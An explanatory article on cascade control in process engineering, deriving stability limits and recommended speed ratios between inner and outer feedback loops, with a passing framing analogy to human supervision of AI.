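# Cascade control when the inner loop is not much faster than the outer loop: stability conditions, and what they imply for human supervision of AI

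## Nested control loops and the rule that the inner one must be faster

Cascade control uses two feedback loops, one inside the other, in which the outer controller's output is the inner controller's target. Engineers use it in chemical reactors, steam boilers, elevators and robots. The slow outer loop regulates the quantity that people care about, such as the temperature of a reactor, while the fast inner loop regulates something closer to the machinery, such as a flow of steam. According to handbooks, the inner loop should be several times faster than the outer one, usually four or five times. This condition also matters outside engineering, because a person who sets tasks for a faster worker or an AI system is in the position of the outer controller.

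According to Skogestad's review of industrial practice, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), process control became a discipline around 1920, when large continuous plants made it impractical to post an operator at every valve. Cascade control came into wide use in the 1930s, and Skogestad counts it among the field's three main inventions.

### One loop: a vessel heated by steam

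A vessel of liquid heated by a steam coil can be controlled with a feedback loop. A sensor measures the liquid's temperature, and a controller compares it with a setpoint, the value the operator wants to hold, say 70 °C. The controller opens the steam valve further when the liquid is too cold and closes it a little when the liquid is too hot. This changes the liquid's temperature, which the sensor sends back to the controller. The loop counteracts disturbances, which are influences the controller does not control, such as a drop in steam pressure, a batch of cold feed or a draught through the building.

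Two kinds of slowness limit how well the loop can work. Suppose an operator switches the controller off, opens the valve by a small fixed amount and watches the thermometer. For the first minute nothing happens, because the steam has to reach the coil and the heat has to pass through the metal. This is the dead time, the delay before an action has any visible effect. Then the temperature climbs, quickly at first and more slowly later, towards a new level. The time it takes to cover about 63% of that climb, counted from the end of the dead time, is the time constant. Suppose it is 20 minutes. (The odd percentage comes from the exponential curve that such a climb follows, and is 1 − 1/e.)

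Those 20 minutes are an open-loop time constant, which describes the vessel with no controller running. To measure the closed-loop time constant, the operator leaves the controller running, moves the setpoint from 70 to 72 °C, and times how long the liquid takes to cover 63% of the two degrees. Changing the open-loop time constant requires altering the equipment, but an engineer can choose the closed-loop one by adjusting how strongly the controller reacts. Skogestad advises against a closed-loop time constant shorter than the effective dead time of the process.

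Most industrial controllers now combine proportional and integral action. Early continuous controllers were purely proportional, so they moved the valve in proportion to the present error. Suppose the valve sits at 40% when the temperature is exactly right and opens another 5% for every degree the liquid is too cold. If the vessel needs 50% to stay warm on a winter day, the controller supplies that only while the liquid is two degrees too cold, so the liquid stays two degrees too cold. Plant operators used to correct this offset by resetting the 40% by hand. According to Skogestad's history, "automatic reset" replaced that manual step and later became the integral mode, in which the controller accumulates past error and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. The drawback is that the accumulation continues for as long as the error lasts, even when a correction is already on its way.

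### What the inner loop is for

If another part of the plant starts drawing steam, the steam pressure drops and less steam passes through the same valve opening. Because the vessel responds slowly, the liquid takes minutes to begin cooling, and the temperature controller does nothing until then. The controller then opens the valve further, but more minutes pass before the extra heat takes effect.

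Cascade control deals with this by adding a flow meter and a second controller. The temperature controller now sets a target for steam flow, say 300 kilograms an hour, and the flow controller moves the valve until the meter shows 300. When the pressure drops, the flow reading drops too, and the flow controller restores the flow before the liquid has time to cool. Flow loops are quick. Shinskey's *Process Control Systems* (1967) gives their natural period, the time they tend to take for one oscillation, as about 1 to 10 seconds. The outer and inner controllers are also called primary and secondary, upper and lower, or (in older books) master and slave.

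An inner loop can greatly reduce the effect of a disturbance. Smith (2010), in *Advanced Process Control Beyond Single Loop Control*, describes a chemical reactor with a water-cooled jacket. When the cooling water arrives 10 °F warmer than before, a single temperature loop lets the reactor temperature drift by almost 2 °F. Adding an inner loop on the jacket temperature keeps the peak deviation under 0.5 °F. However, an inner loop removes only the disturbances that show up in its own measurement. An inner loop on the *flow* of cooling water would not have helped here, because the flow did not change.

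The outer controller must still correct disturbances that enter further out, such as cold feed in the steam-heated vessel. Greg McMillan, a process engineer who has written on the subject for decades, claims in Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips* that a cascade helps with these too, because a fast inner loop lets engineers tune the outer controller more aggressively. MathWorks' *Designing Cascade Control System with PI Controllers*, a worked example for the company's control software, compares a single loop with a cascade on the same simulated process. The cascade rejects inner disturbances much better, but the two designs follow a change of setpoint almost identically. This is compatible with McMillan's claim, because the example gives the outer controller the same speed in both designs and so rules out the improvement he describes.

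The inner loop also reduces the effect of a sticking valve on the outer loop, and in many plants this may be its more valuable use. Friction in the packing around the stem makes a valve stick until the force on it passes a threshold, and then it jumps. Engineers call this stiction. In Smith's reactor, 2% stiction under a single temperature loop makes the reactor temperature keep rising and falling about every 45 minutes, and no tuning removes this cycle. With an inner flow loop, the valve still sticks and the flow still cycles, but with a period of about 1.3 minutes. The reactor responds too slowly to follow such fast changes, so its temperature shows no perceptible deviation, although the valve wears out sooner.

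Valves also affect flow unevenly. The same turn of the stem may change the flow a lot when the valve is nearly closed and very little when it is nearly open, and the process behind the valve often responds unevenly too. In Smith's reactor, the effect of an extra pound of cooling water shrinks roughly tenfold between flows of 100 and 500 pounds a minute. With a single loop, an engineer has to tune the temperature controller for the most sensitive condition and accept sluggish control everywhere else. An inner loop on the jacket temperature contains the unevenness, so the outer controller only has to deal with the relation between jacket temperature and reactor temperature, which is linear.

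Feedback has this effect because it makes the measured flow settle at L/(1 + L) of its target. Here L is the loop gain, the factor by which the inner controller and the valve together amplify an error. With L = 50, the flow settles at 98% of its target. If the valve becomes half as responsive, L falls to 25 and the flow still settles at 96%. Integral action makes L effectively infinite for slow changes, so the remaining gap closes too. Skogestad calls the outcome "seemingly incredible", since the final response no longer depends on the valve's characteristics.

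The unevenness still changes the inner loop's speed. In one of Skogestad's examples, a 50% increase in process gain shortens the closed-loop time constant from 4 seconds to 2.67 seconds. A decrease in gain makes the inner loop slower. The inner loop therefore shields the outer controller from an unreliable valve only if it is fast enough to tolerate some slowing.

### How much faster the inner loop should be

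An engineer who tunes the temperature controller assumes that the steam flow reaches each new target almost at once. Suppose instead that the flow takes ten minutes to follow. While the liquid stays cold, the controller's integral action keeps accumulating error and raising the flow target. By the time the steam arrives, the target is far too high. The liquid overshoots, and the same sequence runs in the other direction. *Cascade Control*, a chapter of an online textbook on industrial instruments, compares this to a supervisor who orders new changes of course before the staff can carry out the previous ones, and so always finds them behind.

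The usual measure of the margin is the separation ratio,

R = τc1 / τc2,

where τc1 is the closed-loop time constant of the outer loop and τc2 that of the inner loop. If the temperature loop in the example has a closed-loop time constant of 10 minutes and the flow loop one of 10 seconds, R is 60 and nobody needs to think about it. If the engineer replaces the flow loop with an inner loop on the temperature of a heating jacket, and that loop needs 3 minutes, R drops to 3.3. Whether this is enough depends on whom one reads.

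Shinskey (1981), in *Controlling Multivariable Processes*, recommends that the inner loop be at least four times as fast as the outer one. Thomas Marlin's textbook *Process Control* gives a factor of about three, as does APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control*, a piece of course material whose answer key adds that twice as fast is generally too slow but may work in some cases. McMillan, an experienced practitioner, has published both four and five. He calls four the "unofficial cascade rule" in one column and repeats it in Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014), but gives five in Control Global's *Checklist for Cascade Control* (2012) and in a one-page list of maxims, *McMillan's Five Rules*. His use of both numbers suggests that the difference matters little.

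| Source | Ratio | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| Marlin | about 3 | critical frequencies |
| APMonitor | at least 3 | speed, without a definition |
| Shinskey | at least 4 | speed, without a definition |
| Control Global | 4 | dead time and open-loop response; separately, closed-loop time constants |
| McMillan | at least 5 | closed-loop response |
| Skogestad and Postlethwaite | at least 5 | closed-loop time constants, as Skogestad reports it |
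| Smith | 5 | speed of response, without a definition |
| MathWorks | 10, in one example | open-loop bandwidth |
| Skogestad | 4 to 10 | closed-loop time constants |

The ratios in the middle column do not form a scale from lax to strict because, as the right-hand column shows, they compare different quantities. A ratio of open-loop time constants describes the equipment, and a ratio of closed-loop time constants describes the tuning. A vessel with an open-loop time constant of 20 minutes and a jacket with one of 5 minutes have an open-loop ratio of 4 however they are tuned, but an engineer can give the same pair a closed-loop ratio of 2 or of 12. McMillan uses both kinds of ratio in his columns. He explains "faster" as a shorter dead time and a quicker open-loop response, and then advises engineers whose inner loop is not fast enough to slow the outer loop until its closed-loop time constant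 is four times that of the inner loop.

Dead time complicates the comparison further, because two inner loops can have the same time constant even if one does nothing for the first minute. NPTEL's *Cascade Control*, an Indian university course, warns that a cascade is unlikely to outperform a single loop when the inner process has a long dead time. A ratio of time constants alone would miss this effect. In his tuning method, Skogestad accounts for dead time by designing the outer controller as if the whole inner loop were a delay equal to its closed-loop time constant plus its dead time.

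Bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency of change that a loop can follow. Critical frequency is the frequency at which a loop would oscillate steadily if an engineer raised its gain to the edge of instability. For the simplest idealised loop, the open-loop bandwidth used in the MathWorks example is the reciprocal of the closed-loop time constant, so a bandwidth ratio of 10 would also mean R = 10. Real processes have dead time and several lags in series, so the two ratios differ. A ratio of critical frequencies cannot be converted to R even in the simplest case, because an ideal first-order loop stays stable however high the gain and therefore has no critical frequency.

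The numbers also serve different purposes. Shinskey gives four as the point below which cascade control stops offering a dynamic advantage, and he does not mention instability there. (Skogestad cites the figure under his own definition of R, which is more precise than Shinskey's wording.) Smith gives five as the point beyond which more speed brings little improvement. When he doubles the inner controller's gain in his reactor example, the jacket temperature follows its target more closely, but he finds the improvement in reactor temperature insignificant. MathWorks uses a comfortable ratio of ten in a demonstration, with an inner bandwidth of 2 radians per second and an outer bandwidth of 0.2, and does not present it as a minimum.

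### Why four or five time constants

The simplest justification for these numbers needs only the exponential curve from the steam-heated vessel. Skogestad assumes that the inner loop, after a step in its target, behaves as a first-order system, so that at time t it has covered the fraction

1 − e^(−t/τc2)

of the distance to the new target.

| Time since the step, in inner time constants | Distance covered | Still missing |
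|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Suppose the outer controller waits one of its own time constants between changes to the flow target. With R = 4, that wait lasts four inner time constants. The flow has then completed 98.2% of the change, so the outer controller can treat its previous instruction as carried out. With R = 2, 13.5% of the change is still missing, and the outer controller bases its next correction on a temperature that does not yet fully reflect the previous correction.

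The table also shows why nobody defends a sharp limit. Going from four time constants to five gains only 1.1 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in a plant. Skogestad goes as high as 10 because R can change after the engineer sets it. Without that risk, a ratio of 10 would be pointless, since less than a hundredth of a percent of the inner loop's response would be missing. If a worn valve or a change in operating conditions makes the inner loop half as fast, a ratio of 4 becomes 2 and 13.5% is missing, whereas a ratio of 10 becomes 5 and only 0.7% is missing. An increase in the gain of the outer process also lowers R, because it makes the outer loop faster. The drawback of wide separation is that it makes the outer loop slower, and the delay is greatest where engineers stack several loops.

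The settling argument is weak as a proof. It leaves out dead time, and it assumes that the outer controller acts once and then waits, whereas ordinary controllers adjust their output continuously while the inner loop is still moving. Whether two such loops will make each other oscillate depends on both, so it cannot be determined from the settling curve of one. Skogestad's calculation treats a pair of idealised loops together, and it also gives a ratio of 4 as the limit for a response without oscillation.

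## At what ratio nested loops oscillate, and when they become unstable

Skogestad's idealised pair of loops oscillates when R is below 4, but it remains stable however slow the inner loop is. Real cascades can become unstable, usually because of dead time, integral action or a badly damped inner loop, all of which the idealised pair lacks. Each of these has its own stability limit.

### Two ideal loops

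Skogestad's equation follows from two statements about the steam-heated vessel. Let y2 be the steam flow and y2s its target, both as departures from their usual values. An ideal flow loop closes the gap between them at a rate proportional to the gap:

τc2 · dy2/dt = y2s − y2.

Extra steam makes the liquid's temperature y1 climb at a steady rate, at least over times too short for heat losses to change much. The outer controller sets the flow target in proportion to the temperature error r − y1, where r is the setpoint. In suitable units of flow,

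τc1 · dy1/dt = y2 and y2s = r − y1.

If the flow followed its target instantly, y2 would equal r − y1, and the temperature would approach the setpoint along the familiar exponential curve with time constant τc1. In this derivation, then, τc1 is the speed the engineer designs for on the assumption of a perfect inner loop. The actual response differs from it as soon as the inner loop takes time. Substituting the second statement into the first gives

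τc1·τc2 · d²y1/dt² + τc1 · dy1/dt + y1 = r.

The solutions of such an equation are built from terms of the form e^(st), and s has to satisfy

τc1·τc2·s² + τc1·s + 1 = 0.

Skogestad reaches the same line through transfer functions, a notation in which multiplying by s stands for taking a rate of change. The two roots, which engineers call poles, are

s = [−1 ± √(1 − 4/R)] / (2τc2).

When R is 4 or more, the number under the root sign is zero or positive, both poles are real and negative, and the temperature settles without oscillating. When R is below 4, that number is negative and the poles are complex, so the temperature oscillates on its way to the setpoint.

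The damping ratio ζ expresses how strongly it does so. A value of 1 or more means no oscillation, and a value of 0 means an oscillation that never dies away. Engineers read ζ off by comparing an equation with the standard form s² + 2ζω0·s + ω0² = 0, where ω0 is the natural frequency, the rate at which the system would swing without any damping. For Skogestad's pair, ω0 = 1/√(τc1·τc2) and

ζ = ½√R.

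The overshoot is the amount by which the first peak exceeds the setpoint change. The standard formula for overshoot as a fraction of that change is e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)), which becomes e^(−π√(R/(4−R))) with the value of ζ above. The last column of the table applies this formula to an operator's setpoint change from 70 to 72 °C.

| R | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | none | 72.00 °C |
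| 3 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 72.01 °C |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4% | 72.09 °C |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% | 72.33 °C |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% | 72.89 °C |

At R = 3 the liquid's temperature still oscillates, but too slightly for a plant thermometer to show. Even R = 2 would satisfy most operators. The oscillation disappears completely at R = 4, but the response changes little just below that limit.

A better reason to stop near 4 is that below that ratio, the real part of both poles is −1/(2τc2), which does not depend on τc1. The swings therefore fade with a time constant of 2τc2 however aggressively the engineer tunes the outer loop, and only a faster inner loop would shorten it. Tuning from R = 4 down to R = 1 brings the liquid to 72 °C sooner, but the temperature then overshoots, and the remaining error fades no faster than before.

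Skogestad also warns that loops start to interact and resonate when R is "typically 3 or less", citing Young (1955). In the ideal pair, if the operator moves the setpoint slowly up and down, the temperature swings wider than the setpoint only if R is below 2. The interaction and resonance that practitioners see at 3 must therefore come from something the ideal pair leaves out.

The ideal pair also cannot become unstable. In an unstable system, a disturbance grows instead of fading. This requires a pole with a positive real part, and a quadratic with three positive coefficients has none. Even at R = 0.25, where the inner loop is four times slower than the intended outer loop, the swings soon fade. The temperature overshoots by 44%, but the next peak above the setpoint is only a fifth as high.

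### Why the outer controller pushes for too long

After the operator raises the setpoint to 72 °C, the liquid is two degrees too cold, so the outer controller raises the steam target. As the liquid warms, the error shrinks and the controller lowers the target again. The steam flow follows late, so it stays above the falling target. When the liquid reaches 72 °C, the target is back at its usual value but the flow is still above it, so the liquid keeps warming. The controller then sets the target below its usual value, the flow again follows late, and the liquid cools too far.

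For a target that falls at a steady rate, the size of the lag is exact: once a first-order loop has caught the slope, it trails the target by τc2. This is why Skogestad's tuning method treats the inner loop as a delay. The lecture slides from his university course, NTNU's *«Advanced» control*, write the approximation as

e^(−θ2·s)/(τc2·s + 1) ≈ e^(−(θ2 + τc2)·s),

where θ2 is the inner loop's dead time and e^(−θ·s) stands for a pure delay of length θ. A master's thesis that Skogestad supervised counts less of the lag. Vassnes (2024), in *Tuning of cascade control systems*, adds only τc2/2 to the dead times of the two processes, following a rule that assigns half of the largest neglected time constant to the delay and half to the smallest time constant that the simplified model keeps.

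This extra delay is small when the inner loop is fast. In an example from NTNU's slides, a heater warms water at one end of a long pipe, and a thermometer sits beyond the other end. The dead time is 100 seconds, and a single temperature loop has a closed-loop time constant of 100 seconds. Adding an inner loop at the heater's outlet, with τc2 = 10 seconds, lengthens the outer time constant to 105 seconds. The increase is half of τc2, as Vassnes's formula prescribes. If τc2 were 100 seconds, the increase would be 50 seconds.

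The approximation works for tuning a slow outer loop, but it is a poor test of stability. If the inner loop were a pure delay of τc2, the pair would oscillate below R = e ≈ 2.72 and become unstable below R = 2/π ≈ 0.64. The true first-order pair oscillates below R = 4 and never becomes unstable. A lag and a delay have nearly the same effect on slow changes, but only the lag weakens fast ones.

Disturbances inside the inner loop produce a related fault. In workshop slides on *Cascade Control*, Krister Forsman describes a concentration controller that sets the target for a flow of dilution water. When the water pressure drops, the flow falls and the slurry becomes too concentrated. The flow controller opens its valve to restore the flow, but if it is slow, the concentration changes noticeably before the flow recovers, and the outer controller raises the flow target as well. Once the flow recovers,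 there is too much water and the concentration dips below its setpoint, so a plot of the concentration shows an S shape. Forsman calls the outer controller's action "in some sense" unnecessary, because the inner loop alone would have dealt with the pressure drop.

### A badly damped inner loop

Feedback opposes an error as long as the correction arrives in time. If the error swings back and forth and each correction arrives half a cycle late, the correction pushes in the same direction as the new error. The oscillation then sustains itself if the correction is as strong as the error that caused it, and grows if the correction is stronger.

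In the ideal pair, the temperature lags the flow by a quarter of a cycle, because it accumulates what the flow delivers. The flow lags its target by less than a quarter of a cycle, however fast it oscillates. The total lag therefore stays below half a cycle, which is another way to see why the pair is stable. But the total can come so close to half a cycle that almost any additional lag will make it reach that point.

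An inner loop that overshoots provides such a lag. Suppose an engineer has tuned the flow controller so aggressively that the flow rings around each new target, with natural frequency ω2 and damping ratio ζ2. The outer loop accumulates as before, with gain K, which takes the place of 1/τc1. The equation for s is now a cubic:

s³ + 2ζ2ω2·s² + ω2²·s + K·ω2² = 0.

Nobody needs to solve it. A test that Edward Routh published in 1877 determines from the coefficients alone whether all the poles have negative real parts. For a cubic s³ + a·s² + b·s + c with positive coefficients, the condition is a·b > c. Here that means 2ζ2ω2·ω2² > K·ω2², or

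ω2/K > 1/(2ζ2).

The left-hand side is a separation ratio, the inner loop's natural frequency divided by the outer loop's designed rate. At ζ2 = 0.7, a typical value for a well-tuned loop, the limit is 0.71, so the inner loop can be somewhat slower than the outer one. The limit rises to 5 at ζ2 = 0.1.

The half-cycle argument gives the same condition. In a second-order inner loop, when the flow target oscillates at the frequency ω2, the flow lags it by exactly a quarter of a cycle and swings 1/(2ζ2) times as wide, or five times as wide at ζ2 = 0.1. The temperature adds the other quarter of a cycle of lag and multiplies the swing by K/ω2. The oscillation sustains itself when the two factors multiply to 1.

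This case shows a weakness in the rule of four. A loop with ζ2 = 0.1 gets 63% of the way to its target, the point that defines τc2, in only 1.25/ω2, but then overshoots and rings for a long time. The stability limit ω2/K = 5 therefore corresponds to R = 4.0, so a cascade with this inner loop could meet the rule exactly and still be at the limit of stability. The 63% time is a good guide to how long a loop takes to settle only if the loop is well damped.

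The same cubic applies to hydraulic position control, because a cylinder's position is the integral of its velocity and the load bounces on the slightly compressible oil like a weight on a spring. *How to Calculate Allowable Loop Gains for Position-control Servos*, an article in the trade magazine Hydraulics & Pneumatics, gives the maximum permissible gain as 6.28 times the damping ratio times the natural frequency in hertz. Since 6.28 is 2π, this is K = ζ2ω2, half of what the Routh test allows. A cylinder that resonates at 10 Hz with a damping ratio of 0.1 may have a gain of up to 6.3 per second, and it would become unstable at 12.6. At this damping, the rule requires a separation ω2/K of at least 10.

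For a heavily damped valve, Hydraulics & Pneumatics gives a different formula, 2.39 times the frequency in hertz, which makes the separation about 2.6. Hydraulics engineers therefore use ratios of both 2.6 and 10, depending on how heavily the faster element is damped.

### Dead time in the inner loop

Dead time delays the signal without weakening it. A fixed delay takes up a larger share of each cycle as the oscillation gets faster, so the phase lag has no upper bound. Any dead time therefore makes instability possible if R falls far enough.

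A natural case is dead time equal to τc2, because this is the tightest setting that Skogestad's rules recommend and the one Vassnes uses for his inner controllers. Write x for the frequency of a swing multiplied by τc2. At that frequency the dead time contributes a lag of x radians and the first-order response contributes arctan x. The accumulating temperature contributes a quarter of a cycle, π/2, and the total must reach half a cycle, π. Hence

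x + arctan x = π/2,

which gives x = 0.86. At this frequency the correction returns with a strength of 1/(R·x·√(1 + x²)), and setting that equal to 1 gives R = 0.88. Below that ratio the oscillation grows. Halving the dead time lowers the limit to about 0.47, and doubling it, against Skogestad's advice, raises it to about 1.6.

The figure of 0.88 assumes, as NTNU and Vassnes both do, that the closed inner loop has a first-order response after a dead time. A real feedback loop with dead time departs from this because its own corrections also arrive late. With the exact expression for an inner loop with these settings, the limit rises to 1.23. The simplification therefore errs on the unsafe side, though both figures are far below 4.

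Dead time also raises the ratio needed for a smooth response. In the simplified model, the slow part of the response stops oscillating only when R reaches 6.2, compared with 4 for the ideal pair. This partly explains why practitioners have trouble at ratios that seem safe for the ideal pair.

### Integral action in both loops

Integral action, which most industrial controllers have, can make a cascade unstable. *Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) gives an example with two processes that accumulate their input, like a tank that fills. Each has a controller with proportional and integral action, and all four gains equal 1. Either loop on its own is stable, with a damping ratio of 0.5, but the two are unstable when connected at equal speed.

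Four quantities describe the system: the outer variable, its accumulated error, the inner variable, and its accumulated error. Each changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all four, and with the gains at 1 the weights in the system matrix of Picallo and colleagues become:

| Rate of change of | Outer variable | Outer accumulated error | Inner variable | Inner accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
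| Outer variable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer accumulated error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner variable | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inner accumulated error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The poles of the system are the roots of the matrix's characteristic equation,

s⁴ + s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1 = 0.

For a quartic with coefficients a3, a2, a1 and a0, all positive, the Routh test requires a1·a2·a3 > a1² + a3²·a0. Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 5, so the system fails the test, in agreement with the paper. Two of the poles are 0.12 ± 1.31i, which produce an oscillation with a period of 4.8 time units that grows by a factor of 1.8 each cycle.

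Picallo and colleagues use the example to motivate a feedforward signal that restores stability, and they do not ask how much separation would have been enough. The Routh test answers that too. Making the inner loop N times faster multiplies the last two rows of the matrix by N, and the characteristic equation becomes

s⁴ + N·s³ + N(N+1)·s² + N(N+1)·s + N² = 0.

At N = 1 this is the previous equation. Inserting the coefficients into the test gives N³(N+1)² > N²(N+1)² + N⁴. Dividing by N² and collecting terms leaves

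N³ − N − 1 > 0,

which holds for N above about 1.325. Because the two loops are identical apart from their speed, N is the separation ratio whichever measure of speed one prefers. Someone tuning a real controller might instead multiply both of the inner gains by the same factor, which changes the shape of the inner response a little. The limit on that factor is 4/3, almost the same.

A cascade just above the limit is stable but hardly usable. It has two oscillations, a slow one mainly in the outer loop and a fast one mainly in the inner loop, and the fast one is more dangerous.

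| N | Damping ratio of the fast oscillation |
|---|---|
| 1 | negative, so the oscillation grows |
| 1.325 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| inner loop alone | 0.50 |

The fast oscillation is still poorly damped at N = 2. Its damping reaches about three quarters of what the inner loop has on its own by N = 4, and nine tenths by N = 10. This calculation differs from Skogestad's and uses different controllers, but it supports the same range.

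Integral action does this because the error it accumulates remains after the outer variable reaches its setpoint. The outer controller built up this sum while the inner loop was responding, and only a period of error in the opposite direction can remove it. The inner controller has accumulated its own sum in the meantime. Each sum adds lag to the loop, and together they add more than the ideal pair would have needed to become unstable.

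Forsman's slides show a cascade close to this point. Somebody had tried to make the outer loop faster than the inner one, with intended time constants of 15 and 40, so R was 0.375. For two ideal loops, the formula predicts a 36% overshoot that decays rapidly. The trend curves instead show a disturbance passing back and forth between the loops, "on the borderline to unstable" in Forsman's words. Two loops like those of Picallo and colleagues would be well past the stability limit at this ratio. Forsman's cascade lies between the two models, as one would expect from controllers with weaker integral action than in the example.

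### An outer process that runs away

For all the limits so far, the engineer can stabilize the cascade by slowing the outer loop until R is large enough. The engineer cannot do this if deviations in the process grow by themselves. This can happen in a chemical reaction that gives off heat, because a warmer reactor reacts faster and so becomes warmer still.

Suppose that the outer variable, left alone, grows as e^(g·t), and that the outer controller acts on it with strength k through an inner loop with time constant τc2. The equation for s is

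τc2·s² + (1 − g·τc2)·s + (k − g) = 0.

Stability requires all the coefficients to be positive. The last one means that the controller must push harder than the process runs away, k > g. The middle one means

τc2 < 1/g,

so the inner loop must be faster than the growth. The second condition does not contain k. If the inner loop is too slow, no tuning of the outer controller rescues the system, and a gentler outer controller may break the first condition as well.

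Picallo and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind. The outer variable grows with a time constant of 1 and the inner one responds with a time constant of 2ε, where ε is a number that the designer can reduce to speed up the inner subsystem. They find that the system is stable only for ε below ½, which is the condition τc2 < 1. With an instantaneous inner loop the outer variable would settle with a time constant of 1, so the limit corresponds to R = 1. The oscillation disappears altogether only from R = 5.8. (In this example ε is 1/(2R). It equals 1/R only when the two subsystems would be equally fast at ε = 1.)

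### The ratio for stability and the ratio for a good response

Real equipment combines several of these features, so the limits no longer apply one by one. Picallo and colleagues simulated a converter that turns direct current into three-phase alternating current, with an inner loop for the current and an outer loop for the voltage. They kept the outer proportional gain at 30 and started the system from zero with inner gains of 50, 100 and 250. In this design the proportional gains set the speeds of the two loops, so the ratios were roughly 1.7, 3.3 and 8.3. The system was unstable at the lowest ratio. At the middle ratio it was stable, but they judged the controller unacceptable because it overshot heavily and settled slowly. At the highest ratio its performance was acceptable.

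Integral action alone does not explain the instability at a ratio of 1.7, because the converter's integral gains are small relative to its proportional gains. The other cause is the 50 Hz rotation of the alternating current, which mixes the two components of the voltage. The voltage controller commands extra current to cancel this mixing, but that current arrives late. If the rotation is left out of the equations, the same gains easily pass the Routh test.

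Vassnes simulated a tank level, with a valve as the inner process, to find the ratio that gives a good response. He scored each setting by the accumulated error and by how much the signal moved up and down, over cases in which gains and delays differed from their design values. He concluded that 5 is a better lower bound than 4. His figure falls between the 4 for the ideal pair and the 6.2 for an inner loop with dead time, although his criterion tolerates some oscillation and the other two figures are for responses with none.

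In the table, the two rows for a ringing inner loop give ω2/K. The others give R, except for the converter, which has the ratio of gains.

| Cascade | Unstable below | Ratio for a good response |
|---|---|---|
| Two ideal first-order loops | never unstable | 4 for no oscillation, 2 for 4% overshoot |
| Inner dead time equal to τc2 | 0.88 (1.23 with the exact inner loop) | 6.2 for no oscillation |
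| Integral action in both loops, equal gains | 1.325 | 4 to 10 for most of the inner loop's own damping |
| Inner damping ratio 0.7 | 0.71 | about 2.6, by the hydraulic rule for heavily damped valves |
| Inner damping ratio 0.1 | 5 | 10, by the hydraulic rule for lightly damped cylinders |
| Runaway outer process, in the example of Picallo and colleagues | 1 | 5.8 for no oscillation |
| Simulated converter | somewhere between 1.7 and 3.3 | 8.3 was acceptable, 3.3 was not |

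## What singular perturbation theory proves about fast and slow loops

The limits in that table came from separate calculations, one for each kind of cascade. Singular perturbation theory, the general mathematics of systems with a fast part and a slow part, covers all of them except those with dead time in a single theorem. If the fast part settles whenever the slow part is held still, and the slow part settles whenever the fast part responds instantly, then the combined system also settles, provided the two speeds are far enough apart. The theorem doesn't specify how far apart, and the formulas that do usually give a much larger separation than the system needs.

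### Splitting the system in two

Mathematicians write such a system in a standard form,

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε · dz/dt = g(x, z).

Here x is the slow state and z is the fast state, and each may stand for several quantities. The functions f and g determine how they change, and ε is a small positive number. Dividing the second line by ε shows that z changes at the rate g/ε, so a smaller ε makes z change faster.

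The steam-heated vessel fits this form. Let x be the number of degrees by which the liquid is too warm, and let z be the amount by which the flow controller has cut the steam below its usual level. With time measured in units of τc1, Skogestad's ideal pair becomes

dx/dt = −z and ε · dz/dt = −(z − x), with ε = τc2/τc1 = 1/R.

The outer controller's target for the cut is x.

The small parameter ε is often a physical quantity that engineers already neglect. Kokotovic (1983), in *Applications of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, gives the example of a direct-current motor, whose speed changes slowly and whose current changes fast. In this example, ε is the inductance of the motor's winding, which most designers leave out.

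The analysis replaces the full system with two simpler ones. Both depend on the quasi-steady state, the value where the fast state would settle if the slow state stopped changing. This value is the solution z = h(x) of g(x, z) = 0. In the vessel, h(x) = x, because the steam cut would settle at its target if the temperature stopped changing.

The reduced system describes the slow state on the assumption that the fast state is always at its quasi-steady value:

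dx/dt = f(x, h(x)).

For the vessel this is dx/dt = −x, whose solution is the exponential curve with time constant τc1 that an engineer assumes when tuning the outer controller.

The boundary-layer system describes the fast state over a time so short that the slow state hardly moves. It holds x fixed and uses a stretched clock, τ = t/ε:

dz/dτ = g(x, z).

For the vessel, the boundary-layer system is dz/dτ = −(z − x), in which the flow controller drives z towards a constant target x. One unit of the stretched time τ is one time constant of the inner loop. The term "boundary layer" comes from fluid dynamics, where Ludwig Prandtl used it in 1904 for the thin layer of fluid next to a solid surface, and in control it refers to a short interval of time.

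The split works only if g(x, z) = 0 determines z, at least locally. Kokotovic shows how this can fail with two capacitors joined by a small resistance. If ε is the resistance and the states are the two voltages, both voltages look fast. Setting ε to zero then shows only that the voltages are equal, not what their common value is. Using a weighted average of the two voltages as the slow state solves this, because the current through the small resistance does not change that average. Applying the theory to nested loops therefore requires first working out which quantity is actually slow.

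### Two theorems

Andrey Tikhonov proved the basic approximation theorem in work published in 1948 and 1952. It has three main conditions. The quasi-steady state must be isolated from any other solution of g = 0. The fast state must converge to the quasi-steady state when the slow state is held fixed at any value. The fast state must also start close enough to converge. Under these conditions, the true solution approaches that of the reduced system over any finite time interval as ε shrinks. The slow state stays close to the prediction from the start, but the fast state does so only after the boundary layer has passed.

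The operator's setpoint change from 70 to 72 °C illustrates both points. At the start, the liquid is two degrees too cold. In the reduced system, the extra steam is already flowing, but the actual flow is still at its usual level. If τc1 is 10 minutes and τc2 is 1 minute, the flow takes about four minutes to catch up, and the temperature lags slightly behind its predicted curve during that time.

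| R | Largest gap between true and predicted temperature |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 °C |
| 10 | 0.14 °C |
| 100 | 0.02 °C |

The gap is roughly proportional to ε once R is large.

Tikhonov's theorem covers finite time intervals, so it does not establish stability, which concerns behavior as time goes to infinity. A solution can stay near the prediction for an hour and still drift away from it over a month. *On Tykhonov's Theorem for Convergence of Solutions of Slow and Fast Systems* (Lobry, Sari and Touhami, 1998) therefore treats the infinite interval separately.

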